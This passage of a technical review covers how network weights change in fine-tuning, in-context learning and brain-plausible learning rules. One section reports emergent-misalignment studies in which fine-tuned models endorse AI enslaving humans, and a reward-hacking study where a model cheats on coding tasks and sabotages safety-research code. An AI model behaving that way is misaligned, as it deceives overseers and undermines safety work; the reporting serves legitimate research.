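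If switching off a feature at one checkpoint lowers accuracy, the model was using that feature at that point in training. Bayazit and colleagues mostly estimated such effects from gradients, which is much faster than switching off thousands of features but, as they acknowledge, does not guarantee that the effects are causal. Even a perfect test at one checkpoint can't show how training would have gone if the feature had never formed.

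To find that out, researchers have to alter training itself, as Nanda and colleagues did with weight decay and Olsson and colleagues did with the architecture. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) did this with a language model that learns by filling in missing words. During ordinary training, some attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and the model's grammatical abilities improved soon afterwards. When the researchers trained models with an added loss term that discouraged this attention pattern, the models did not develop the same grammatical abilities, which shows that the pattern was necessary for them. But models given this penalty only briefly, early in training, ended up better than normally trained models, apparently because the pattern competes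 with other useful structures while it forms.

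## Experiments on trained language models: fine-tuning and learning from the prompt

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model a little further, which is less expensive than changing a whole training run. Researchers choose the new data, know the weights before and after, and can measure how the model's behaviour changes. These experiments show that the size of a change in behaviour is only loosely related to the size of the change in the weights. A model can also learn from its prompt without any change in its stored weights.

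### How many weights change

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the published weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. The models were trained with seven algorithms, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. In every case, training left roughly 70% to 95% of the parameters effectively unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, the figure was 86% after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement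 learning were spread over nearly all the weight matrices (the tables of weights between layers).

The researchers then listed the parameters that had changed and retrained the starting model with all the others frozen. With DPO, 94.0% of the parameters ended at the same values as in the full run. With PRIME, an algorithm that also scores intermediate steps, 90.5% did. Average test scores were slightly higher than after full training, at 41.9 versus 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 versus 69.8 for PRIME.

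These percentages are inflated because the frozen parameters match almost automatically. If 77% were frozen in the PRIME experiment, as the published PRIME model would suggest, only a little more than half of the trained parameters matched. All of them matched when the tolerance was ten times looser, but fine-tuning often changes a weight by no more than that tolerance. The test scores are better evidence that training only the changed subset is enough, but finding that subset required a full training run first.

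The contrast between the two methods also depends on the training text. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparse changes come mainly from training on text the model was already likely to produce. Removing an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model had almost no effect on how many parameters changed.

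### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. A stored weight of about 0.02 changes only if the update exceeds about 0.00006, which is half the local gap, because a smaller update rounds back to the old value.

| Size of weight | Gap between stored values | Update needed to change it |
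|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 |

In reinforcement learning, one step typically moves a weight by about 0.000001 to 0.000003. Training systems therefore keep a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format in which such small updates can add up, and round it to the less precise bfloat16 format to run the model. If each step moves a weight of 0.02 by 0.000001 in the same direction, its rounded copy changes after about 60 steps.

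*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured weight changes during reinforcement learning in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. Training adjusted nearly every weight in the higher-precision master copy, but most of the adjustments were too small to change the rounded bfloat16 value.

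Researchers can miss small weight changes, depending on how they count them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. They instead checked whether the stored bfloat16 values were identical. By this count, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in the models they examined, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

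*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) remeasured two models with the fixed tolerance, and the results show how much the counting method matters.

| Model | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, identical stored values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 77.4% | 53.8% |

Reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning usually does, but the share it changes is not always 5% to 30%. A weight's stored value can stay the same even when training computed updates for it.

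Updates too small to register in bfloat16 can also have a large combined effect. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. After a single training step, accuracy rose from 17% to 84% when the model ran in float32. Most of the changes were too small to register in the bfloat16 copy, which stayed at 19% for three successive steps. One step can hardly have taught the model logic, so it presumably brought out an ability or a way of answering that the model already had.

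Gao and Gao then replaced ordinary rounding with random rounding up or down, with the odds set so that the rounded value equals the original on average. They also computed the training loss on the same rounded copy of the model that generated the answers. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, the new method did better in 18, about the same in six and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 percentage points. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the benefit may differ in larger ones.

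### Does rounding explain the pattern?

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the pattern of unchanged weights but doesn't cause it. They agree that most of the sparsity disappears at a high enough learning rate, and they cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it mostly vanished in float32. But the master copy of the weights accumulates small updates, so a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction will eventually cross a rounding boundary. In their view, the pretrained model determines which weights training pushes this way.

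The evidence includes five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, the overlap is the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either. In one block of the network, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

They also rewrote the weights in two layers of another model while keeping its output exactly the same, much like the ReLU rescaling described earlier. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rewritten layers but remained high in the others. The location of the changes therefore depends on both the function and how the pretrained weights implement it.

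However, rounding could produce both results. Small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily than large ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. Runs that start from the same model have the same small weights, so this alone would make the sets of weights they change overlap more than chance. Rewriting a layer changes which of its weights are small, which would remove the overlap. Comparing the float32 copies from separate runs would be a better test.

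They also compared the strongest directions in each weight matrix before and after training, a test that doesn't depend on counting stored changes. Supervised fine-tuning rotated these directions considerably, while reinforcement learning left them nearly in place. The same contrast appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model that reached similar mathematics scores with either method. This suggests a real difference between the two methods, although part of it may be that supervised fine-tuning made larger changes overall.

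### Nearly full-rank or compressible?

The singular value decomposition described earlier can also split a weight update into separate directions, and each singular value is the strength of one direction. The rank of the update is the number of directions with nonzero strength. A low-rank update can be compressed because a few directions are enough to describe it.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Other researchers have described such updates as almost rank-1. Both descriptions can be true, although they seem to conflict.

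Suppose an update has 100 directions, one with a strength of 10 and 99 with a strength of 1 each. Its rank is 100, the number of directions. Its stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. This is 199 ÷ 100, or about 2, because one direction is much stronger than the rest.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that real updates combine a few strong directions with a long tail of weak ones. The table compares random noise with updates from supervised fine-tuning of a half-billion-parameter model. In the table, energy means squared strength.

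| | Fine-tuning update | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Stable rank, as a share of the maximum | 9.7% | 43.6% |
| Energy in the strongest direction | 4.2% | 0.6% |

The bottom two rows show that the changes from fine-tuning are much more concentrated than they appear in the top row, where they look almost like noise. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of published models with up to 8 billion parameters. In some pairs, rounding may account for many of the weak directions.

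A concentrated update is not necessarily useful. Of the datasets Altaf tried, text with its words scrambled produced the most concentrated updates. An update can also do serious damage that is not apparent from its size and rank. A random update as large as the one from post-training barely changed a standard rank measure of the model's weights, but cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%.

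To find out which directions matter, researchers have to remove some of them and test the model. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest direction alone preserved nearly all the gains in mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning. Preserving the gains from supervised fine-tuning took more directions. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the weights moved nearly in a straight line over the course of training, and that checkpoints rebuilt from a single direction kept most of the trained models' performance on mathematics.

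Researchers can also restrict the update in advance. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and, for each large weight matrix, train two small matrices whose product is added to it. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a version with 16 directions per matrix to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Training adjusted about 40 million parameters, and the model scored 78.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 78.4% after full fine-tuning.

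So a compressible update is often enough for the mathematics benchmarks that dominate this research. But full fine-tuning may make a different change, and the weak directions in its update may still affect other tasks. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also reports that changes to how a model processes its input are hard to capture with simple low-rank matrices.

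### Do separate runs change the same weights?

Researchers also disagree about how much the updates from separate training runs overlap. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the parameters changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But Wu and colleagues found that updates from separately trained reasoning models were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) in almost every layer.

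Two training runs can change exactly the same weights in unrelated ways. For example, one run might change four weights by +1, +1, −1 and −1, while another changes the same four by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Multiplying the changes pair by pair gives 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero, so the two updates are orthogonal. Mukherjee and colleagues measured which weights changed, while Wu and colleagues measured the direction of the changes.

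Near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the runs reached different solutions, since two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The models Wu and colleagues compared also came from different training projects. Runs with more in common can move the weights in the same directions, as DPO did in Altaf's experiments whether its preference labels were real or half of them had been swapped at random.

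Wu and colleagues also tested whether the updates could be combined by merging pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, using several methods that average or add weight changes. Merged supervised models scored higher on school mathematics than the average of the two original models, while merged reinforcement learning models scored lower. Changes that each improve a model on their own may therefore interfere when combined, even if they affect many of the same weights.

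### A narrow dataset with broad effects

The number of changed weights and the rank of the update don't show how far a new behaviour will spread. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code.

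After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, as graded by another model. Some answers recommended harmful acts or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers, and neither did a model trained on secure code or one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. What the model learned therefore depended on the intention that the examples implied, not on the code alone.

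The effect has appeared in many models, but its size varies widely. The version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. In *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found that the rate rose from 0.07% before fine-tuning to 0.68% after. Asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, roughly doubled the rate. The replication supports the claim that the effect exists, but 20% is not a typical rate for all models.

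Other data can produce a much stronger effect in open models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and nearly all the answers were coherent. They also made a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned by training a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one direction in one weight matrix.

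Such a small change can have wide effects if it activates a feature the model already uses in many situations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a fine-tuned model's average activations during misaligned answers and subtracted its average during aligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers. Removing it from fine-tuned models greatly reduced their misalignment, even in models trained on a different dataset.

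Researchers at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which resemble the crosscoders described earlier but analyse one model at a time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that was strongly active on text by or about morally questionable characters and that controlled much of the misaligned behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make the model behave well again. Both studies intervened on the activations, so they give causal evidence that these directions affect the misaligned behaviour, but they do not show that one direction explains every case.

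In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to give bad advice only on the chosen subject by penalising changes to their other answers. The general solution, in which the bad behaviour spreads beyond that subject, fits the training examples too, but it reached a low loss with a smaller change in the weights and was more stable. Gradient descent therefore tends to find the general solution first.

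Broad misalignment can also result from reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its misalignment spread much less to other situations. As with the security class, changing the context changed what the model learned from similar behaviour.

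### Learning without changing a stored weight

A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt defines several invented words, the model may use them correctly in its answer. The model's weights don't change, and a new conversation starts without the examples.

In-context learning improves a network's performance within a prompt by changing its activations, so it is a clear exception to the claim that a network learns only by adjusting its weights. Earlier training had to adjust the weights to make this possible. The question is what procedure the activations carry out.

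### Attention as a step of gradient descent

One proposal is that the model runs a learning algorithm in its activations. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) constructed a single attention layer that does this for linear regression, which means finding the linear rule that best fits a set of examples.

Suppose the prompt gives two examples of the rule y = 2x, with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 4, and the model has to predict the output for 3. Ordinary gradient descent could start with the rule y = wx and w = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ 2 = −5. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises w to 1, and the prediction for 3 rises from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

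An attention layer can get the same result without computing w. Attention compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them, giving more weight to those that match better. In a simplified version called linear attention, the match is a product. The new input, 3, gives matches of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6 with the two examples. Multiplying each match by its example's target and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying this sum by a fixed factor of 0.1, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, gives 3.

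The general formula, for N examples and a learning rate η, is

prediction for x = (η/N) × sum over examples of yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ · x is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two inputs. A second layer can take another step. After the first, the part of each target left to explain is 1 for the first example and 2 for the second. Another gradient step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. The attention layers use the same stored weights for every prompt, and w is only a way of describing what their activations do.

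Von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear attention layers on many random regression problems, and a single trained layer made nearly the same predictions as their construction. Gradient descent on the stored weights had therefore produced a network that carried out a gradient step on each prompt. But the networks used simplified attention and were trained on little except regression problems, so the result shows what training can produce under favourable conditions.

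Even for linear regression, trained transformers may use a better method than gradient descent. Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, found that the predictions in successive layers approached the answer much faster than gradient descent would. The predictions more closely matched a version of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

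### Context as a temporary weight update

Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a description that doesn't depend on regression. In a transformer block, attention passes its output to a layer of ordinary weights. Call those weights W, the attention output without the context a, and the attention output with it a′. The context changes the layer's total from Wa to Wa′. Adding the following update to W, while keeping the original output a, has exactly the same effect:

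ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. The update has rank 1 because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

For example, suppose a single unit has weights of 2 and 3. If the context changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the unit's total rises from 2 to 5. The formula gives a weight update of (3, 0), so the temporary weights are 5 and 3. Applying them to the original attention output (1, 0) also gives 5.

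This makes in-context learning look like a brief, low-rank fine-tuning run, but each question needs its own temporary weights, whereas fine-tuning produces one set that the model uses for every question. For example, suppose the same context changes the attention output for a different question from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The required update is now (0, 2), which gives weights of 2 and 5.

The formula is also an algebraic identity. It holds even for an untrained network or a context that makes the answer worse, so it can't explain why useful examples help. Dherin and colleagues show that adding the context token by token produces a series of updates that resemble gradient steps, but the loss these steps reduce changes with each token. Their main result covers only a single block and the first token generated, so it does not show that a full language model learns by gradient descent as it processes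 a prompt.

### What real language models do

In 2022, Dai and colleagues applied the gradient-descent idea to real language models and reported that examples in a prompt changed GPT models in ways that resembled fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that untrained models, which could not learn from examples, got similar scores on such comparisons. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model is carrying out gradient descent.

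Deutch and colleagues also identified a difference in how information flows. When a model reads a prompt, each layer uses only what comes from the layers below. In fine-tuning, however, the gradient for an early weight depends on the later weights, as in the two-weight chain. A model would need some extra mechanism to imitate, in one forward pass, the fine-tuning of all its layers.

In-context learning also behaves differently from gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and found that the order and number of examples affected them differently. They also point out that the theoretical constructions use specially arranged weights or training on regression problems, while language models learn to predict text.

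Sometimes it makes little difference whether the answers in the prompt are correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the labels in classification examples with random ones, and accuracy fell only slightly across 12 models. A gradient step on random labels would give no useful information about the correct rule. The examples probably helped the models identify a task they had already learned, by showing its subject, format and possible answers. Later work by Wei and colleagues found that larger models could follow reversed labels, so identifying a familiar task is only part of the explanation.

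Researchers have also found compact representations of the task itself. Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they added the result to the model's activations in a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads in 12 models with the induction heads described earlier. Removing the function-vector heads impaired learning from a few examples more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

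A prompt can also reorganise a model's representations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid, in positions unrelated to their meanings. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. With enough of this text, the model's activations for the words took on the shape of the grid, with neighbouring words having similar activations. These representations formed without any change to the weights, unlike those that training produced in the small networks described earlier, and they depended on the sequence remaining in the prompt.

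## Simulated learning rules that a brain could carry out

Almost every network described so far was trained with gradients computed by backpropagation, which also set the weights that let a language model learn from its prompt. If brains can't run backpropagation, synapses and weights might have little in common except that both change during learning. Theorists have therefore looked for learning rules that use only signals a nerve cell could plausibly receive, and have tested them by training simulated networks.

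### Why backpropagation looks impossible in a brain

Francis Crick made the best-known early case against the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation in *The Recent Excitement about Neural Networks* (1989). Backpropagation sends error information back along the same connections that carried the activity forward. In a brain, this would require signals to travel rapidly back along the axon from each synapse to the cell body, which Crick thought highly unlikely.

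Separate feedback fibres could carry the errors instead, but they would need copies of the forward weights. In the two-weight chain, the first weight's gradient of −0.32 depended on the second weight, which was 0.4. In a brain, those weights would be synapses on two different cells. To deliver the right error to the first cell, the feedback synapse would also need a strength of 0.4 and would have to match every later change in the forward synapse. Theorists call this need to copy weights the weight transport problem.

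Each hidden cell also needs its own error signal, which can be positive or negative. One cell may need to fire more while its neighbour needs to fire less, so a chemical released over a wide area cannot correct both. A negative error, such as −0.8, is hard to signal because a cell can't fire at a negative rate.

Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation runs forward, stores every activation and then runs a separate backward pass, whereas cortical cells receive signals from lower and higher areas all the time. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, add that gradient descent can change a weight from positive to negative, but an excitatory synapse doesn't become inhibitory. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, in *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit*, still describe a consensus among neuroscientists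 that the brain is unlikely to use backpropagation.

Leaving out the feedback avoids these problems but works badly. Galloni and colleagues trained the hidden layers of a digit-recognition network with a Hebbian rule and gave error information only to the output layer. The hidden units became selective, but many responded most strongly to something close to the average image of a digit, and the network classified poorly.

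### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Random Synaptic Feedback Weights Support Error Backpropagation for Deep Learning*, found that the feedback weights need not be copies at all. Their rule, feedback alignment, gives each feedback connection a random weight and never changes it. If "error" means the target minus the output, the two rules differ in one term:

backpropagation: hidden error = forward weight × output error

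feedback alignment: hidden error = fixed random weight × output error

In both cases, the change in a weight is the learning rate × the error at the receiving unit × the activity of the sending unit. (For non-linear units, the slope of the unit's function is a further factor.)

It is surprising that this works, because the random feedback weight may have the wrong sign. In the two-weight chain, which again starts with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and a target of 1, a feedback weight of −0.7 makes the first weight fall when it should rise. If the steps are very small, the output drops from 0.2 to about −0.2. By then the first weight is negative, which makes the hidden activation negative, so the second weight falls until it is negative as well. Both weights then grow in size until the output reaches 1, ending at about −1.36 and −0.74. The feedback weight is still −0.7, but the second weight now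 has the same sign, so the feedback changes the first weight in the direction that reduces the error.

This alignment is not guaranteed in larger networks. In simulations by Galloni and colleagues, excitatory cells sent both the forward and the feedback signals, so all these weights were positive and partly aligned from the start. When the feedback weights were held fixed, the alignment got worse during training.

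Other rules let the feedback weights learn. In Kolen and Pollack's 1994 scheme, the forward and feedback weights receive the same change at each step, and both decay slightly. If a forward weight and its feedback weight start at 0.4 and −0.7 and decay by 1% per step, the gap of 1.1 shrinks to about 0.05 after 300 steps, whatever shared changes they receive. But the scheme transports weight changes instead of weights, and Galloni and colleagues point out that this isn't local either. Another group of rules uses random fluctuations in activity, which pass through the forward synapses and so carry information about their strengths. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a version for spiking cells, called Spike-based Alignment Learning.

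### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the cells adjust their activity to reduce the prediction errors before any weights change. In Rao and Ballard's influential 1999 version for the visual cortex, higher areas predict the activity of lower ones. The same equations can also be used to predict a label from an image, which makes predictive coding easier to compare with backpropagation.

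For the two-weight chain with an input of 1, let h be the hidden activity, a the first weight and b the second. There are two errors:

hidden error = h − a

output error = target − b × h

During settling, the network holds the output at its target and changes h to reduce the sum of the squared errors:

change in h ∝ b × output error − hidden error

Each weight then changes by the learning rate × the error at the receiving unit × the activity of the sending unit.

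With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and a target of 1, h rises from 0.5 to about 0.776. The output error falls from 0.8 to 0.690, and the hidden error settles at b times the output error, or 0.276. Backpropagation also multiplies the output error by b to get the hidden error, but the weight updates differ because predictive coding changes h before updating the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, predictive coding adds 0.028 to a and 0.054 to b, while backpropagation adds 0.032 and 0.040.

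Predictive coding and backpropagation give identical weight updates if the updates use the predictions from before the network settles. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, call this the fixed prediction assumption. They therefore treat the two rules as closely related answers to the credit assignment problem.

Predictive coding explains how a network's own activity could produce error signals, but it does not solve the weight transport problem, because settling still multiplies the output error by b. Classical versions also pair each representation cell with its own error cell, and there is little anatomical reason to expect such exact pairs.

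### Activity that changes before the weights

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring Neural Activity before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning beyond Backpropagation* that settling is an advantage in its own right. In what they call prospective configuration, the cells first settle into the pattern of activity that the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to reach. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and activity changes only as a result.

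One example is a bear that sees a river and expects the sound of water and the smell of salmon. One day it hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear, but still smells the fish. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

A network with one hidden unit and two outputs is enough to show the difference. Suppose the input is 1 and all three weights are 1, so the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell. The new targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. The table shows the result of one training step at a learning rate of 0.1.

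| | Before | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from river to hidden unit | 1 | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Weight from hidden unit to sound | 1 | 0.900 | 0.956 |
| Weight from hidden unit to smell | 1 | 1.000 | 1.022 |
| Predicted sound | 1 | 0.810 | 0.924 |
| Predicted smell | 1 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

Backpropagation lowers the shared first weight, which also lowers the predicted smell, even though that prediction was correct. In prospective configuration, the hidden activity first settles at two-thirds, where the network would predict too little smell, so the weight to smell rises to compensate. This step is smaller overall, and it also does less harm for the same benefit. For each 0.1 drop in the predicted sound, the predicted smell drops by about 0.053 with backpropagation and 0.016 with prospective configuration.

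The two principles therefore make different predictions about animals. With prospective configuration, hidden cells should change their firing as soon as the outcome is known, before their synapses change, and a connection whose prediction was correct may still grow stronger. Song and colleagues also compared simulations with older behavioural experiments. In one, rats learned to fear a noise and a light that came together before a shock. After the light appeared several times without a shock, the rats feared the noise more. The network using prospective configuration reproduced this increase, but the one trained by backpropagation didn't. The match is encouraging, but psychologists have other explanations for the effect, and behaviour alone can't show what the cells did.

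### Target propagation

Target propagation sends desired activities down the network instead of errors. *Difference Target Propagation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives each layer a feedback function g, which learns to reconstruct that layer's activity from the activity of the layer above. The target for a hidden layer is then

hidden target = hidden activity + g(target above) − g(activity above)

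and the forward weights change to bring the layer's activity closer to its target.

In the two-weight chain, the output is 0.4 times the hidden activity, so a well-trained g multiplies by 2.5. Suppose the hidden activity is 0.5, which makes the output 0.2, and the output's immediate target is 0.28. The hidden target is then 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.7, which would produce an output of 0.28. Backpropagation multiplies the output error by 0.4, whereas target propagation divides the desired output change by 0.4. The two methods give the same direction of change in this chain, but their directions can differ considerably in a network with many units per layer.

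The feedback weights can learn from local information, because the layer only has to compare its own activity with the reconstruction. But the method depends on an accurate reconstruction. A layer that passes 1,000 activities to ten output units discards most of the information, and no feedback function can recover it.

### Learning from noise

Node perturbation needs no feedback weights. Each unit adds a little random noise to its activity, and every unit receives the same report on whether the result got better or worse. A unit whose activity happened to be higher when the loss fell should be more active next time:

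change in weight = −learning rate × change in loss × (the unit's noise ÷ noise variance) × input

If the hidden unit in the two-weight chain receives noise of +0.1, its activity becomes 0.6, the output becomes 0.24 and the loss falls from 0.32 to 0.2888. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.0312, nearly the same as the 0.032 from backpropagation. The noise reaches the output through the second weight, so its effect on the loss already depends on that weight.

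The drawback is a very noisy estimate. If 1,000 units all matter equally and all receive noise at once, the effects of the other 999 obscure any one unit's effect on the loss. The random part of that unit's update is about 32 times (the square root of 999) as large as the useful part, and it takes about 1,000 trials of averaging to bring the two to the same size.

García Fernández and colleagues nevertheless argue that such zeroth-order methods, which use only measurements of performance, describe biological learning better than gradient methods do. In their view, the brain's own noise helps it explore. Songbirds are a plausible case because they have a brain area that makes their song more variable. The researchers accept that these methods generally need more samples. The methods therefore seem less suited to learning a face from one meeting than to learning a song syllable, which a bird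 can repeat thousands of times.

### Errors in dendrites

Another group of rules uses the shape of the pyramidal cell to separate activity from errors. Signals from lower areas arrive near the cell body, and much of the feedback from higher areas arrives on the apical dendrite. In a 2018 model by Sacramento and colleagues, inhibitory cells learn to cancel the expected feedback, so the signal left in the dendrite is an error.

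Galloni and colleagues built on this idea in a method they call dendritic target propagation. For each excitatory cell,

dendritic signal = feedback excitation − local inhibition

change in forward weight = learning rate × dendritic signal × slope × input activity

where the slope is 1 if the cell is active and 0 if it isn't. The inhibitory synapses on the dendrite change until this signal is close to zero during ordinary perception. If the feedback is 0.6, for example, the inhibition comes to match it. When a teaching signal changes the activity of the layer above and the feedback rises to 0.7, the inhibition doesn't predict the change, and the dendrite is left with a signal of 0.1. This both strengthens the active inputs and raises the cell's firing, which passes the correction on to the next layer down.

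The simulated network had two hidden layers, each with 500 excitatory cells and 100 inhibitory cells. Half of the inhibitory cells acted on the dendrites. After training on 20,000 or 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one image at a time, the network classified the digits accurately. On a smaller task, separating points on intertwined spirals, its accuracy was comparable to backpropagation's.

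When the synapses onto the dendrite-targeting inhibitory cells stayed at their random starting values, the inhibition failed to cancel the feedback and the network performed poorly. Training those synapses with a simple Hebbian rule fixed most of the problem. Hebb's rule could therefore have an important role in the brain even though it can't assign credit alone.

Several rules for the forward weights, all based on experiments, worked about equally well as long as they used the dendritic signal, either directly or through the change in firing it caused. A classical rule with no error term did worse. The feedback weights were learned too, using the change in the upper cell's activity after the teaching signal arrived, and they stayed better aligned than fixed feedback weights.

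The model matches the brain's anatomy more closely than most, but it does not fully solve the problem of timing. It runs for 15 time steps with only the image and another 15 with the teaching signal, and some of its rules compare the two periods. The researchers also tested 30,000 settings of learning rates and similar quantities for each version of the network. Evolution might have found good settings too, but a rule that works only when finely tuned is a less convincing account of the brain.

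### Separate error cells

Max and colleagues put the errors in separate cells instead. In their model, each cortical area has one population of pyramidal cells for representations and another for errors. Representations travel between areas in one direction, and errors travel in the other. An error cell multiplies the error it receives by the slope of the local representation cell's response, then passes the result to that cell and to error cells in the next area. A forward synapse changes according to

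rate of change in weight = (voltage in the cell body − voltage predicted from the dendrite) × input firing rate

If the error cells are silent, the dendrite predicts the cell body's voltage fully and the weight stays the same. Learning runs continuously, without separate phases. Real cells respond with a delay, which would mix up errors from successive inputs. To prevent this, the firing rate in the model depends partly on how fast the voltage is changing, so it anticipates where the voltage is heading. (This "prospective coding" is a different idea from prospective configuration.)

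The simulated tasks were small. A network with five representation cells and five error cells learned to balance a pole on a cart about as well as the standard control algorithm that served as its teacher. Another network, with six cells in all, learned to report whether two signals separated by a delay had the same sign.

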